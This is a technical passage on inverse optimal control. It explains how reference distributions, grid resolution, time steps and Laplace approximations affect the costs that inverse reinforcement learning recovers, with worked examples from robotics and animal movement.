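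A reference also removes the dependence on the time step that remained when the analyst recorded the beetle at fixed intervals. The beetle's displacement u over a time Δt has mean κΔt and variance Δt. The reference is the same motion without drift, which has mean zero and the same variance. The logarithm of the ratio of the beetle's density to the reference density is κu − κ²Δt/2. The u² terms, whose weight previously changed with Δt, cancel. This leaves a reward of κ per metre of progress and a penalty of κ²/2 per minute, for any Δt.

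### Doors, corridors and unequal cells

In the square-and-lane example, suppose the reference walk takes each door with probability ½. Inside the square, it moves right or up with equal probability until it meets a far wall, which it then follows to the goal. The square's paths have a total reference probability of ½, however many there are, and the lane's single path has the other ½. All paths have the same cost, so the model predicts equal use of the square and the lane at every n. If 90% of people choose the square, its fitted extra cost is −log 9 ≈ −2.20 on every grid. With plain path counting, the sign of the fitted cost depended on the grid.

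This reference fixes the split between the doors, but paths inside the square still gather around the diagonal as the cells shrink, because each walk has more independent steps and their effects average out. Halfway to the goal, the standard deviation of the horizontal position falls from 1.4 m with 1 m cells to 0.45 m with 10 cm cells. With plain counting, it fell from 1 m to 0.32 m.

The beetle's reference doesn't lose its randomness in this way because a move of length h represents h² minutes, so the variance per minute stays the same. A robot that crosses cells at a constant speed takes a time proportional to h, and its variance per minute falls with h. A reference therefore has to keep the same spread in physical units at every resolution, as well as having probabilities that add up to 1. One option for the robot is a reference walk that chooses a direction once per metre at every resolution.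 The standard deviation then stays at 1.4 m, but the model's states have to include the current direction.

The reference distribution also needs to account for unequal cell sizes. In the corridor from the first section, unequal cells produced a false cost difference of 1.82 between the two end cells. Making each cell's reference probability proportional to its width removes this difference, because 1.82 is the logarithm of the ratio of the two end cells' widths.

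The same weights apply to moves. If the reference density of moving from state xᵢ to a point x is p(x | xᵢ), the reference probability of landing in cell j, with centre xⱼ and volume Vⱼ, is approximately

p(xⱼ | xᵢ)Vⱼ / Σₖ p(xₖ | xᵢ)Vₖ.

Volume means length on a line and area on a floor. Leaving out the volumes makes a region with smaller cells more probable at every step, in proportion to the number of cells it contains. When the density varies a lot across a cell, integrating it over the cell is more accurate than using its value at the centre, as it was for the robot's rounded corrections.

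### Control as a departure from passive dynamics

The reference has been a bookkeeping device so far, but in one class of control problems it also has a physical meaning. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes an agent that can choose the probabilities of its next state directly. The passive dynamics p(x′ | x) specify what happens if it does nothing. If it imposes different probabilities π(x′ | x), it pays the relative entropy of π with respect to p. Todorov allows any cost q(x) for being in a state, so the total for one step is

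q(x) + Σ π(x′ | x) log(π(x′ | x)/p(x′ | x)).

Let v(x) be the value function, which here means the smallest expected total cost from x onwards. It satisfies

v(x) = q(x) + min over π of Σ π(x′ | x) [log(π(x′ | x)/p(x′ | x)) + v(x′)].

Define z(x) = exp(−v(x)) and G(x) = Σ p(x′ | x)z(x′). The sum being minimised equals the relative entropy of π with respect to p(x′ | x)z(x′)/G(x), minus log G(x). Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best choice is π(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x)z(x′)/G(x). What remains is v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), or

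z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x)z(x′).

The equation is linear in z, which gives linearly solvable control its name. It is also the backward recursion for Z with a reference probability added to each step. Multiplying the best π along a path gives the path's passive probability times exp(−total q), divided by z at the start. The distribution with the smallest relative entropy therefore also describes how an optimal agent behaves under this control penalty. The agent's behaviour is random because suppressing some of the noise would incur too large a penalty, not because the agent makes mistakes.

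With a reference distribution, Z is finite for any positive cost per step q(x), because the weights of the moves from a state add up to exp(−q(x)), which is then below 1. On a plain grid with K moves per cell, the cost per step had to exceed log K.

### The limit of small steps

Suppose that, without control, x drifts at rate a(x) and noise adds σ² to its variance per unit of time. Over a short step Δt, the state cost is q(x)Δt and the next state is normally distributed with mean x + a(x)Δt and variance σ²Δt. Expanding z around x gives

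average of z(x′) ≈ z + aΔt z′ + ½σ²Δt z″,

where z′ and z″ are the first and second derivatives of z. Replacing exp(−qΔt) by 1 − qΔt, cancelling z from both sides and dividing by Δt leaves

q z = a z′ + ½σ² z″.

This differential equation contains neither the cell width nor the time step, so a grid model that approximates it well gives nearly the same answer at any fine resolution. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) derive the multidimensional version in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*.

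A control that adds a drift u shifts the next state's distribution by uΔt, and the relative entropy between the shifted and unshifted normal distributions is u²Δt/(2σ²). As Δt goes to zero, this gives the familiar quadratic penalty of u²/(2σ²) per unit of time, and the agent's best control is u = σ²z′/z.

For the beetle, a = 0 and σ = 1. At a distance d from the food, z = exp(−d√(2q)), so the best drift is √(2q) towards the food. Setting this equal to κ gives q = κ²/2, the limit in the table. A simpler calculation gives the same value. At a steady speed u, each metre takes 1/u minutes and has a cost of (q + u²/2)/u, which is lowest at u = √(2q). The recovered 9.65 is therefore the cost per minute at which a speed of 4.39 m per minute best balances time and effort.

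### The link between noise and control cost

In this framework the analyst can choose any state cost, but the noise determines the control cost. *Path integral formulation of stochastic optimal control with generalized costs* (2014) explains that control through a noisier channel must have a lower cost than control through a quieter one. For example, if a boat's random motion has a standard deviation three times as large sideways as forwards, a sideways correction has one ninth the control cost of a forward correction of the same size.

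*The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) still needs this condition to derive its formula for the optimal cost. A single positive constant must relate the noise covariance to the control costs in every state and at every time. Changing the constant rescales all the control costs together, but it can't change the cost of one direction relative to another. If the boat's real effort is the same in both directions, the recovered state cost q has to make up the difference and will be wrong.

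Noise and control must also act in the same directions. Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter states the rule that anything control can achieve could also happen by chance, and vice versa. Wind that pushes a car sideways breaks this rule if the car's controls can't push it sideways. The pendulum with a motor at its base satisfies the rule if the disturbances are random torques, because the motor and the disturbances then both directly change only the angular velocity.

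### Fitting the value function first

Ordinary MaxEnt IRL searches over costs and has to solve the forward problem again for every cost it tries. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, search over value functions instead. Suppose the data consist of recorded transitions from x to x′. The best control gives such a transition the probability p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′))/G(x). Taking logarithms and dropping the term that doesn't contain v gives the function to minimise,

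Σ a(x′)v(x′) + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)),

where a(x′) counts the transitions that end in x′ and b(x) counts those that begin in x. The function is convex in v, and evaluating it doesn't require solving the forward problem. Once v is known, the cost of each state follows from

q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)).

This formula holds for tasks that end at a goal. For tasks that continue indefinitely, it determines q only up to a constant.

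Suppose the value on the beetle's grid falls by w at each mark towards the food. The model's odds of a forward move are exp(2w), so matching the data gives w = κh, a fall of 4.39 per metre at every cell width. The plain fit had the same property, because its Z also fell by a factor of exp(−κh) per mark. So in this example, the grid affects only the calculation of the cost from the value.

That step is sensitive to errors when cells are small. Suppose sampling error raises v by 0.01 in only one cell. The cost of a move from that cell also rises by 0.01. Dividing by h² turns this into an error of 1 per minute with 10 cm cells and 100 per minute with 1 cm cells, compared with a true cost of 9.65. An analyst with limited data has to smooth the value function, and the smoothing determines how much detail the recovered cost can show.

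Dvijotham and Todorov describe MaxEnt IRL as the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), a review, makes the same point about a wider class of control problems. MaxEnt IRL and the model with uniform passive dynamics predict the same paths if the cost can adjust, but they return different costs. With K moves in every cell, the MaxEnt IRL cost is higher by log K per step. If the number of moves varies between cells, so does the difference. A fit with a separate cost for every state can account for this variation, but a fit with only a few features may distort their weights.

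Dvijotham and Todorov's experiments mostly test whether their method works on data from a linearly solvable problem, the kind of problem it assumes. They placed the pendulum on a 70 by 70 grid with a time step of 0.1 and supplied the exact transition probabilities of the optimal controller. Their method recovered the optimal control almost perfectly, with an average cost of 13.06. Two earlier IRL methods had average costs of 57.21 and 41.15 and took far longer.

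A second test used a grid world with obstacles and ordinary actions, each of which succeeded 90% of the time. Dvijotham and Todorov approximated the problem with a linearly solvable one, with no guarantee of accuracy. The resulting behaviour was 6% worse than the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% worse on one of size 40. MaxEnt IRL gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. Both grids used a discount factor of 0.5 per step, so the larger grid wasn't a refinement of the same problem in physical units.

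Only the third test used a limited sample. From 12,000 transitions of a pendulum that had to swing like a metronome, a fit with a separate value for each state did poorly. Ten Gaussian bumps gave a much better value function once the fit could also move and reshape them. Dvijotham and Todorov initially place the bumps where the demonstrators spent most time, so the value function has the most detail there. (An analyst implementing the method should take the passive dynamics from the 2012 chapter, because the 2010 paper's formula mistakenly includes the control in their mean.)

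The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that a fitted value function may be useful only for dynamics similar to the demonstrator's. A cost can be used to calculate behaviour for a different vehicle or robot, so an analyst who needs to do this should convert the value function into a cost, even though the conversion magnifies sampling errors.

### Sampled states in place of a grid

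The linear equation needs a set of states and their passive transition probabilities, but the states don't have to form a grid. In *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, Ha and Choi (2016) sample states at random and keep the value-first fit. They build features from the passive dynamics to reduce the number of values to estimate.

Two nearby starting points lead to different distributions after one passive step but almost the same distribution after many, so a small set of smooth functions is then enough to describe them all. Diffusion wavelets apply this idea repeatedly, with level j corresponding to roughly 2ʲ steps. The method also produces finer functions that hold the detail lost between levels. Ha and Choi fit the value with the coarse functions first and propose adding fine ones in places the demonstrators visit often. Walls affect the functions automatically,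 because passive motion takes a long time to get from one room to the next.

Ha and Choi's example has 25 rooms in five groups of five, with 100 sampled states per room and a time step of 0.1. At level 3, or about eight steps, the fit uses 421 functions, and they report that it recovers the value and the cost almost exactly. At level 8, or about 256 steps, 25 functions remain, and the recovered cost contains errors but still shows which groups of rooms the agent prefers.

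The sampling implies 2,500 states, but the paper later describes the 421 functions as "out of 3000", so it isn't clear how large the reduction was. Ha and Choi also gave the fit the exact visit frequencies of the optimal controller, which is equivalent to unlimited data. The experiment shows that a few hundred functions can represent this value function, but not how well a fit would estimate them from real recordings. The sampled states also stay the same at all levels, so the experiment changes only the resolution of the value.

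Coarse features can affect behaviour even when they represent the value well overall. *Multiscale Abstraction, Planning and Control using Diffusion Wavelets for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ha and Choi, 2016), a companion paper on control with a known cost, reduced 40,000 functions for a simulated quadrotor to 1,444. The quadrotor still reached its goals but made detours. If real demonstrators took direct routes, a fit restricted to such coarse functions might have to misrepresent the cost to match those routes.

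### How sampling density enters the reference

Ha and Choi's IRL paper computes the passive probabilities by evaluating a normal density at every sampled state and dividing by the sum over all samples. This is correct only if the samples are evenly spread. Suppose a robot stands in a doorway between two rooms of equal size, one with 100 samples and the other with 400. A passive step should lead to either room with probability ½, but the formula gives the second room a probability of 0.8. If demonstrators enter both rooms equally often, the second room's fitted value will be higher than the first's by log 4 = 1.39 to compensate.

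Let Ψ(x) be the sampling density. The formula multiplies the passive density of each next state by Ψ, so the fitted value contains an extra log Ψ. When the time step is short, this is equivalent to adding a drift towards the denser samples, equal to σ² times the slope of log Ψ. With σ = 1 and a density that doubles every metre, the reference would drift 0.69 m per unit of time, although the real system has no such drift. Adding more samples with the same uneven density doesn't remove it.

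The extra terms affect the recovered cost less evenly than the value. When the analyst converts the value into a cost, these terms cancel deep inside an area of constant density but remain where the density changes. An unevenly sampled floor could therefore produce a false cost near the boundary between sparse and dense samples.

The correction is the cell-volume rule in another form, because each sample stands for a volume proportional to 1/Ψ. In the companion paper, Ha and Choi divide each normal density by Ψ at the destination before normalising, which lowers the probability of moving to crowded samples. They suggest estimating Ψ from the samples if it is unknown. The IRL paper omits this division, which probably matters little in its example, where every room receives 100 samples, but would matter if an analyst sampled more densely near obstacles or demonstrations.

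### Down-weighting similar trajectories

A reference doesn't have to come from a random walk. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, start with a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and likes both routes equally. Adding two near copies of the right-hand route lowers the predicted probability of going left from ½ to ¼ in the usual exponential model. Their alternative, LESS, divides a trajectory's weight by its similarity to all the available trajectories:

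P(ζ) ∝ exp(−cost of ζ) / D(ζ), where D(ζ) = Σ s(ζ, ζ̄).

Here s(ζ, ζ̄) is the similarity between trajectories ζ and ζ̄, and the sum becomes an integral when trajectories form a continuum. LESS is MaxEnt IRL with a reference distribution proportional to 1/D. D depends on whole trajectories rather than single steps, so the backward recursion can't compute Z, and Bobu and colleagues work with finite sets of trajectories.

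Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with 77 people recruited online. In the control condition, which offered one good route on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good route went left. Another 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. The usual model predicts 23% and LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the usual model's prediction but not from that of LESS. With 37 people, the standard error of that share is 8 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a modest effect of the extra routes. The researchers set the density by hand to one on the left and three on the right, so the study tests the principle of grouping similar routes but not a particular formula for similarity.

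Simulations with known preferences gave a less one-sided result. Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and inferred the preferences with both. Inference was more accurate with whichever model had generated the data. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on people choosing as it assumes.

The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm through three household tasks. They repeated the inference with different random sets of 10 to 1,000 alternative trajectories and measured how much the conclusions varied. For the task of keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from single demonstrations with up to 100 alternatives, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the usual model was more consistent. They could not measure accuracy because nobody knew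 the participants' true preferences.

### Choosing a similarity measure

Bobu and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian function of the distance between two trajectories' features. If length is the only feature in the square-and-lane example, all paths are equally similar, so D is the same for all of them and the lane has the same probability as under plain counting. If the only feature is the door, recorded as 0 or 1, and paths through different doors have zero similarity, each door gets half the probability at every resolution.

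But a Gaussian never falls exactly to zero. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the similarity between paths through different doors is exp(−12.5), or about 0.0000037. With 1 m cells, the 12,870 paths through the square add only 0.05 to the lane's D, and the lane's probability is 49%. With 0.5 m cells, 601 million paths add about 2,240, and the probability falls to 0.04%. The probability therefore still depends on the grid, although the dependence starts at a finer resolution. A similarity measure that is exactly zero beyond some distance would prevent this.

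The published rule sets the bandwidth to the value that makes the sampled trajectories most likely under a smoothed estimate of their own density. As printed, the sum in this estimate includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as the bandwidth approaches zero. The rule would therefore give a bandwidth of zero, where LESS is the same as the usual model if all trajectories have different features. Leaving each trajectory out of its own sum avoids this.

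The features that define similarity can also differ from those in the cost. People may regard two routes as alike because both pass to the right of an obstacle, even if they don't care which side a route takes. Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators who judged similarity by two features that the robot didn't know about. LESS still inferred preferences better than the usual model, but the researchers caution that this result could reverse if a missing feature completely separated the options.

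### The reference as an assumption about behaviour

The recovered cost depends on the reference distribution, which describes what the demonstrator would do if every path had the same cost. Suppose a breeze carries an inactive beetle towards the food at b metres per minute. Repeating the calculation with this reference gives a limiting cost of (κ² − b²)/2 per minute. This is 9.65 in still air, about 5.2 in a breeze of 3 m per minute, and zero when b = κ, where the breeze alone accounts for the beetle's progress. In a breeze of 5 m per minute the cost is about −2.8, so the same recorded motion would suggest that the beetle prefers to take longer to reach the food.

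The recordings alone can't determine b. They determine only the product of the reference probability and exp(−cost), so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter uses this freedom to convert action costs into passive probabilities proportional to exp(−action cost). Frequent and accurate recordings do determine the variance of the noise, because control changes the drift but not the variance in the continuous-time model. They also determine the drift, but only as the sum of the passive drift and the control.

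Plain counting also makes an assumption, because it uses a reference in which every path has equal weight. The random walks that Burda and colleagues studied show how strong that assumption can be on irregular grids. This reference also changes whenever the analyst changes the cells. An assumed breeze of 3 m per minute might be wrong, but it means the same thing on a 1 m grid and a 1 cm grid, and other researchers can dispute it.

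This reply shows only that plain counting isn't neutral, not that a particular reference is right. An analyst can measure a machine's passive dynamics by switching off its motor, but can't do the same with an animal or a person. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* applies the linearly solvable model to animals, subtracting the relative entropy between controlled and passive motion from the reward of each state. Such a study has to specify how the animal would move without control. A similar study of pedestrians would have to do the same, and people don't normally wander at random when they have nowhere to go.

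Comparisons between groups depend less on this choice. The beetle with twice the drift has a limiting cost 29.0 per minute higher than the first beetle's for any b, because b²/2 cancels in the difference. In the square-and-lane example, changing the reference probabilities of the doors shifts every group's fitted extra cost by the same amount.

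## Fitting the cost without a grid by local approximation

A reference distribution can stop the recovered cost from growing as the cells shrink, but the analyst still needs a discrete set of states and a sum over the paths between them. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) avoid both by replacing the sum with an integral over continuous actions, which they estimate from the shape of the cost around each demonstration.

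### The likelihood of a demonstration

The method applies to deterministic systems with a fixed number of steps, T. The starting state and the actions then determine the whole path. Let u be the list of all the actions in a demonstration, d numbers in total, and let C(u) be the total cost of the path. A vehicle with two controls and 100 steps, for example, has d = 200. The MaxEnt model becomes a density over action lists,

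P(u) = exp(−C(u)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−C(ũ)) dũ.

For most costs this integral has no formula. Close to the demonstration, however, the cost is approximately

C(ũ) ≈ C(u) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = ũ − u.

Here g is the gradient of the cost and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the cost curves. Completing the square gives

−C(ũ) ≈ −C(u) + ½ gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g).

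The last term is the exponent of a Gaussian. If the cost curves upwards in every direction, its exponential integrates to (2π)^(d/2)/√|H|, where |H| is the determinant of H. Dividing exp(−C(u)) by the resulting estimate of Z cancels C(u) and leaves

log P(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The Laplace approximation replaces a distribution with a Gaussian that has the same slope and curvature at a point. Levine and Koltun use rewards instead of costs, which reverses the signs of g and H, so their formula contains the determinant of the negative Hessian. Without the minus sign, the formula would take the logarithm of a negative number whenever d is odd.

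### What the two terms reward

The quantity ½ gᵀH⁻¹g estimates, from the local slope and curvature, how much further the demonstrator could have lowered the cost. Fitting favours costs that make this quantity small. Minimising it alone would lead to a cost of zero, which no demonstrator could lower. The term ½ log|H| prevents this by favouring costs that rise steeply around the demonstration.

Maximizing the likelihood also sets the overall scale of the cost. Multiplying the cost by k multiplies the missed saving S by k and adds (d/2) log k to the log likelihood, where d is the number of action variables, so the best scale is k = d/(2S). At that scale, the missed saving averages ½ per action variable. The fitted scale is therefore smaller for a more erratic demonstrator and grows without limit for a perfect one, for which S = 0.

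For the robot that makes sideways corrections u at a cost of θu², the gradient g is 2θu and the Hessian H is 2θ. The log likelihood is −θu² + ½ log(θ/π), and the approximation is exact because the cost is quadratic. With an average u² of 0.01, the likelihood is highest at θ = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, the true value. Rounding the same data to cells gave lower estimates of θ.

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, g and H are weighted sums of the features' gradients and Hessians. The analyst computes those feature gradients and Hessians once per demonstration and doesn't have to solve the forward problem each time the weights change. The approximate log likelihood is concave in the weights wherever H is positive definite (the cost curves upwards in every direction), so a fit that stays in this region can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best point in the region.

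### Computing time

H is generally a full d by d matrix because an early action influences every later state. Solving for H⁻¹g takes time proportional to the cube of the path length, so a demonstration ten times as long takes about 1,000 times as long to process.

Levine and Koltun linearise the dynamics around the demonstration, so a path ten times as long takes only ten times as much computation. Each step's cost depends only on the state and action at that step, and an action affects later states only through the states in between. With linear dynamics, the algorithm can use this structure to work along the path in both directions, solving for H⁻¹g and |H| with a set of small matrices for each step. In their tests, this faster version and the full calculation gave similar results.

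### The exact case: linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The Laplace approximation is exact if the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Suppose the same robot now also pays for being away from the centre of a corridor. It is x metres from the centre, makes a correction u and pays ru² + q(x + u)². Suppose the steps after this one contribute p(x + u)² to −log Z, and let s = q + p. Completing the square gives

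ru² + s(x + u)² = (r + s)(u + sx/(r + s))² + rs/(r + s) x².

The correction is therefore normally distributed with mean −sx/(r + s) and variance 1/(2(r + s)). The last term is passed back to the previous step, which gives the recursion p = rs/(r + s). With r = 50 and q = 25, p is zero after the last step and approaches 25 within a few steps going backward. Far from the end, the robot corrects half its offset each second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.071 m.

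Running the calculation in reverse recovers the cost. The observed variance of 0.005 gives r + s = 100. Half the offset is corrected, so s is half of that sum. Therefore s = 50, r = 50, p = 25 and q = 25. The calculation uses no grid cells, and its computing time is proportional to the number of steps.

With more dimensions, small matrices replace these numbers. Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015), in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, used this form to predict hand movements from depth-camera recordings. Their state contains the hand's position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, which would need a billion cells at ten cells per dimension. They use causal entropy and allow for random disturbances. Disturbances of constant size add only a constant to the value function, so they don't change the action probabilities. (The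 matrices that the paper calls costs enter the exponent with a plus sign, so they act as rewards.)

*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extended the method to two people who influence each other. In a simulation with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, the extended method recovered the true weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 from 2,000 trajectories. The same model had generated the data, so this mainly tests the implementation. Fitting the model to pairs who coordinated perfectly gave weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6. These pairs varied their actions about 1.9 times as much, and the extra variance lowered the fitted weights.

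### Experiments on navigation and robot arms

Levine and Koltun tested their method on simulated navigation in a plane and on robot arms with a motor at each joint. The true reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits, plus a penalty on the squared actions. In most tests, they fitted the reward using the squared actions and 25 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps as features.

One baseline was MaxEnt IRL with both states and actions on a grid. Another was Dvijotham and Todorov's value-first method, with discretised actions. This method can't learn costs that depend on actions, so the researchers gave it the true weight of the action penalty.

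Each recovered reward was scored by how much less true reward the best paths under it earned than the true best paths, starting from 32 new states. This score doesn't depend on the recovered reward's overall scale, and it measures behaviour rather than the accuracy of individual weights.

For navigation, Levine and Koltun used two sets of demonstrations. Globally optimal demonstrations followed the best path. Locally optimal ones came from improving random action sequences until no small change helped, so they could take a poor route overall. The local method converged to the correct behaviour with either set, but MaxEnt IRL did not when the demonstrations were locally optimal. They also report that MaxEnt IRL suffered from discretisation error.

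This comparison can't show how much of the baseline's error came from its grid cells. MaxEnt IRL compares each demonstration with all other paths, so at any grid resolution it would infer the wrong cost from a demonstrator who took a poor route. The test on a two-link arm is more informative because its demonstrations were globally optimal. The baseline still did worse there, which the researchers attribute to a larger discretisation error from the arm's complex dynamics. But the two methods also approximate Z differently, and the paper reports no runs with different cell widths.

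The local method's clearest advantage is in computing time. Each link adds an angle and a velocity to the state, and MaxEnt IRL became intractable beyond two links. The local method's computing time grew only moderately with more links, and the quality of its rewards hardly changed.

Levine and Koltun also recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles, with continuous steering, acceleration and braking. For the aggressive and evasive styles, the average speed under the learned reward was within 1 km/h of the average in held-out recordings. For the style that followed other cars closely, it was 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3 km/h in the recordings. Nobody knows the drivers' true costs, so this comparison measures only how well the learned reward predicts their driving.

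### The time step

The local method has no cells and doesn't count paths, so neither can distort the recovered cost. It still has a time step, which the analyst has to include in the cost. Suppose an agent chooses a velocity u at each step, at a cost of θu²Δt. The velocity then has variance 1/(2θΔt), and the displacement in one step, uΔt, has variance Δt/(2θ). Over a duration T there are T/Δt independent steps, so the total displacement has variance T/(2θ) for any time step. This is random motion with σ² = 1/(2θ), and the cost θu² equals the control penalty u²/(2σ²) from linearly solvable control.

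If the cost per step is θu² instead of θu²Δt, fitting the same motion gives a weight of θΔt instead of θ. Shortening the step from 0.1 s to 0.01 s would then divide the fitted weight by ten. Any cost on states also needs the factor Δt, or it will grow relative to other costs as the number of steps increases.

Even with Δt included, the fitted θ is stable across recording intervals only if successive velocities vary independently, as the model assumes, but people's velocities change smoothly. Suppose a walker's speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and each deviation from the average lasts several seconds. The variance is 0.04 at any recording interval, so the fitted θ is 1/(2 × 0.04 × Δt), which is 12.5 for steps of 1 s and 125 for steps of 0.1 s. With shorter steps, the fit counts one slow deviation as more independent observations. Using acceleration as the action may help, if it varies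 more independently from step to step.

### Units and coordinates

The integral for Z also depends on the coordinates used for the actions. As with differential entropy, changing the units does not affect the fit, but a nonlinear change of coordinates does.

Suppose the cost of a speed u, in m/s, is 4(u − 1)². If the analyst measures volume in u, the density is proportional to exp(−4(u − 1)²), and the most likely speed is 1 m/s. If the analyst measures volume in log u, the density per unit of speed is proportional to exp(−4(u − 1)²)/u. This moves the peak to 0.854 m/s, a root of 8u² − 8u + 1 = 0, although the cost hasn't changed.

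In the inverse problem, the error is in the opposite direction. If the recorded speeds have a density proportional to exp(−4(u − 1)²) and the analyst uses log u as the action, a flexible fit returns the cost 4(u − 1)² − log u. This cost is lowest at 1.11 m/s, so the demonstrators seem to prefer a higher speed than the 1 m/s they actually prefer.

The logarithm causes another problem if speeds can be arbitrarily close to zero. The cost never rises above 4 as log u falls towards minus infinity, so the exact Z is infinite. The Laplace approximation is still finite because it uses only the curvature near one point.

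*Principles of Robot Autonomy* writes Z as an integral over trajectories without specifying how to measure their volume. For continuous actions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) defines the policy's density relative to a stated reference measure, so readers can see the choice of measure and dispute it.

### Where the local approximation fails

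The method uses only the neighbourhood of each demonstration, so it doesn't account for the choice between separate routes. In the square-and-lane example, suppose the square has carpet everywhere and the lane has none. The carpet cost is then constant along every path through the square, and small changes to the path don't alter it. The gradient and Hessian of the carpet cost are therefore zero, and the fit can't recover the carpet weight even if 90% of people choose the square. Plain MaxEnt IRL does give an estimate in this example, though it depends on the grid.

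This limitation becomes an advantage when demonstrations are only locally optimal. A driver may take every bend well on a poor route, and the fit can learn from the driving without assuming the route was the best one. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that when demonstrations are globally optimal, methods that use global optimality can learn more from each demonstration.

If carpet covers only part of a floor, a feature that is 1 on the carpet and 0 elsewhere has zero slope except at the carpet's edge, where its slope is undefined. Levine and Koltun say that discontinuous features are poorly suited to their method. An analyst could smooth the edge, but the recovered weight would then depend on the width of the smoothing. For example, suppose a walker keeps 0.3 m from the edge although a slightly closer path would be shorter. The analyst smooths the edge with a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−y/w)),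 where y is the distance into the carpet. If the fit balances the slopes of the carpet cost and the path-length cost at the walker's position, reducing w from 0.2 m to 0.1 m multiplies the weight on carpet by 1.7, and reducing it again to 0.05 m multiplies the weight by another 9.2.

Fine features can also make a demonstration look more probable than it is. Suppose the cost has a row of identical dips and each recorded action lies at the bottom of one. Halving the spacing without changing the depth quadruples the curvature, which adds ½ log 4 = 0.69 per action to the local log likelihood. The exact likelihood stays the same, because the demonstrator could now have chosen from twice as many dips. Using the local likelihood to choose the width of the features would therefore tend to make them too narrow. Even without a grid over the states, the resolution of the features must still be chosen,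 as with the 25 bumps in the navigation test.

The approximation also needs the cost to curve upwards around the demonstration. If it curves downwards in some direction, the Gaussian integral is infinite. This can easily happen with Gaussian bumps, because a bump that rewards being near a place makes the cost curve upwards only within one standard deviation of its centre. Levine and Koltun describe the problem as a demonstration in a valley of the reward instead of on a peak.

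The best weights should avoid such cases, but the fit needs a starting point where it can evaluate the likelihood. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that has no slope and curves equally in every direction. They double its weight until every Hessian has the right sign, then gradually force it to zero during the fit. Removing the feature too quickly can make the calculation unstable. Checking only that the determinant is positive isn't enough, because two directions of downward curvature also make it positive.

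Muench and colleagues tested the approximation with known rewards by simulating a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. They computed the behaviour both by repeated local expansion and by solving a discretised version of the problem. The average paths were close, though the local method sometimes found a slightly worse solution. The two methods also agreed on the spread of paths for the pedestrian, whose rewards were quadratic, but the local method predicted too little spread for the car, whose reward for yielding was not quadratic. The scale of a fitted cost depends on the spread, so this error could bias the cost.

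### Fitting on a graph and refining locally

Levine and Koltun's approximation needs a path to expand around. During fitting, this path is the demonstration, but a robot using the recovered cost in a new room has no demonstration to expand around. In *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, Byravan, Montfort and colleagues get the path from a graph, using the two-stage method mentioned earlier.

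One method builds a graph by sampling 210,000 positions of a seven-jointed arm around the straight line from start to goal and connecting each to its 15 nearest neighbours. It doesn't use the demonstrations to place the nodes, because a new task wouldn't have any. It replaces each demonstration with a nearby path through the graph, then fits an ordinary MaxEnt model to these paths. A linear-quadratic model then turns sampled graph paths into smooth motion.

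On held-out scenes, the arm reached an object from the required side without a collision in 90% of trials for one side and 88% for the other. When it had to keep a can upright, it succeeded in only 66% of trials, up from 45% without smoothing. The researchers suspect that the graph was too sparse to represent small changes in tilt. In seven dimensions, 210,000 nodes is fewer than six per dimension, and halving the spacing would take about 27 million nodes.

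*Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, 2015) replaced the linear-quadratic model with an optimiser that minimises the cost learned on the graph plus a penalty for jerky motion. In one task, the arm had to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. The lowest-cost graph paths were above electronic objects at 11.1% of their points. Sampling several graph paths, optimising each and keeping the one with the lowest cost reduced this to 1.2%, compared with 2.1% for the human demonstrations. Starting the optimiser from random paths instead gave 3.1%, so the learned cost was useful even when the starting paths did not come from the graph.

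The weights are fitted on the graph, before the optimiser refines the paths. The graph model depends on the number of paths, and each node has at least 15 neighbours, so part of the fitted cost per step offsets the number of available moves. A constant feature in the model can absorb this part. The constant has no effect during refinement because the optimiser keeps the number of points on a path fixed.

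Other distortions can remain. The sampling covers a larger volume in the middle of the movement than near its ends, and in seven dimensions the extra samples there are too few to keep the nodes equally dense. A penalty per node therefore becomes a larger penalty per unit of joint movement near the start and goal. The optimiser also sums the learned cost over the points of a finely interpolated path, and the researchers set the weight of that cost relative to smoothness by hand. Neither paper compares graphs of different sizes, and the earlier one leaves tests of sparsity to future work.

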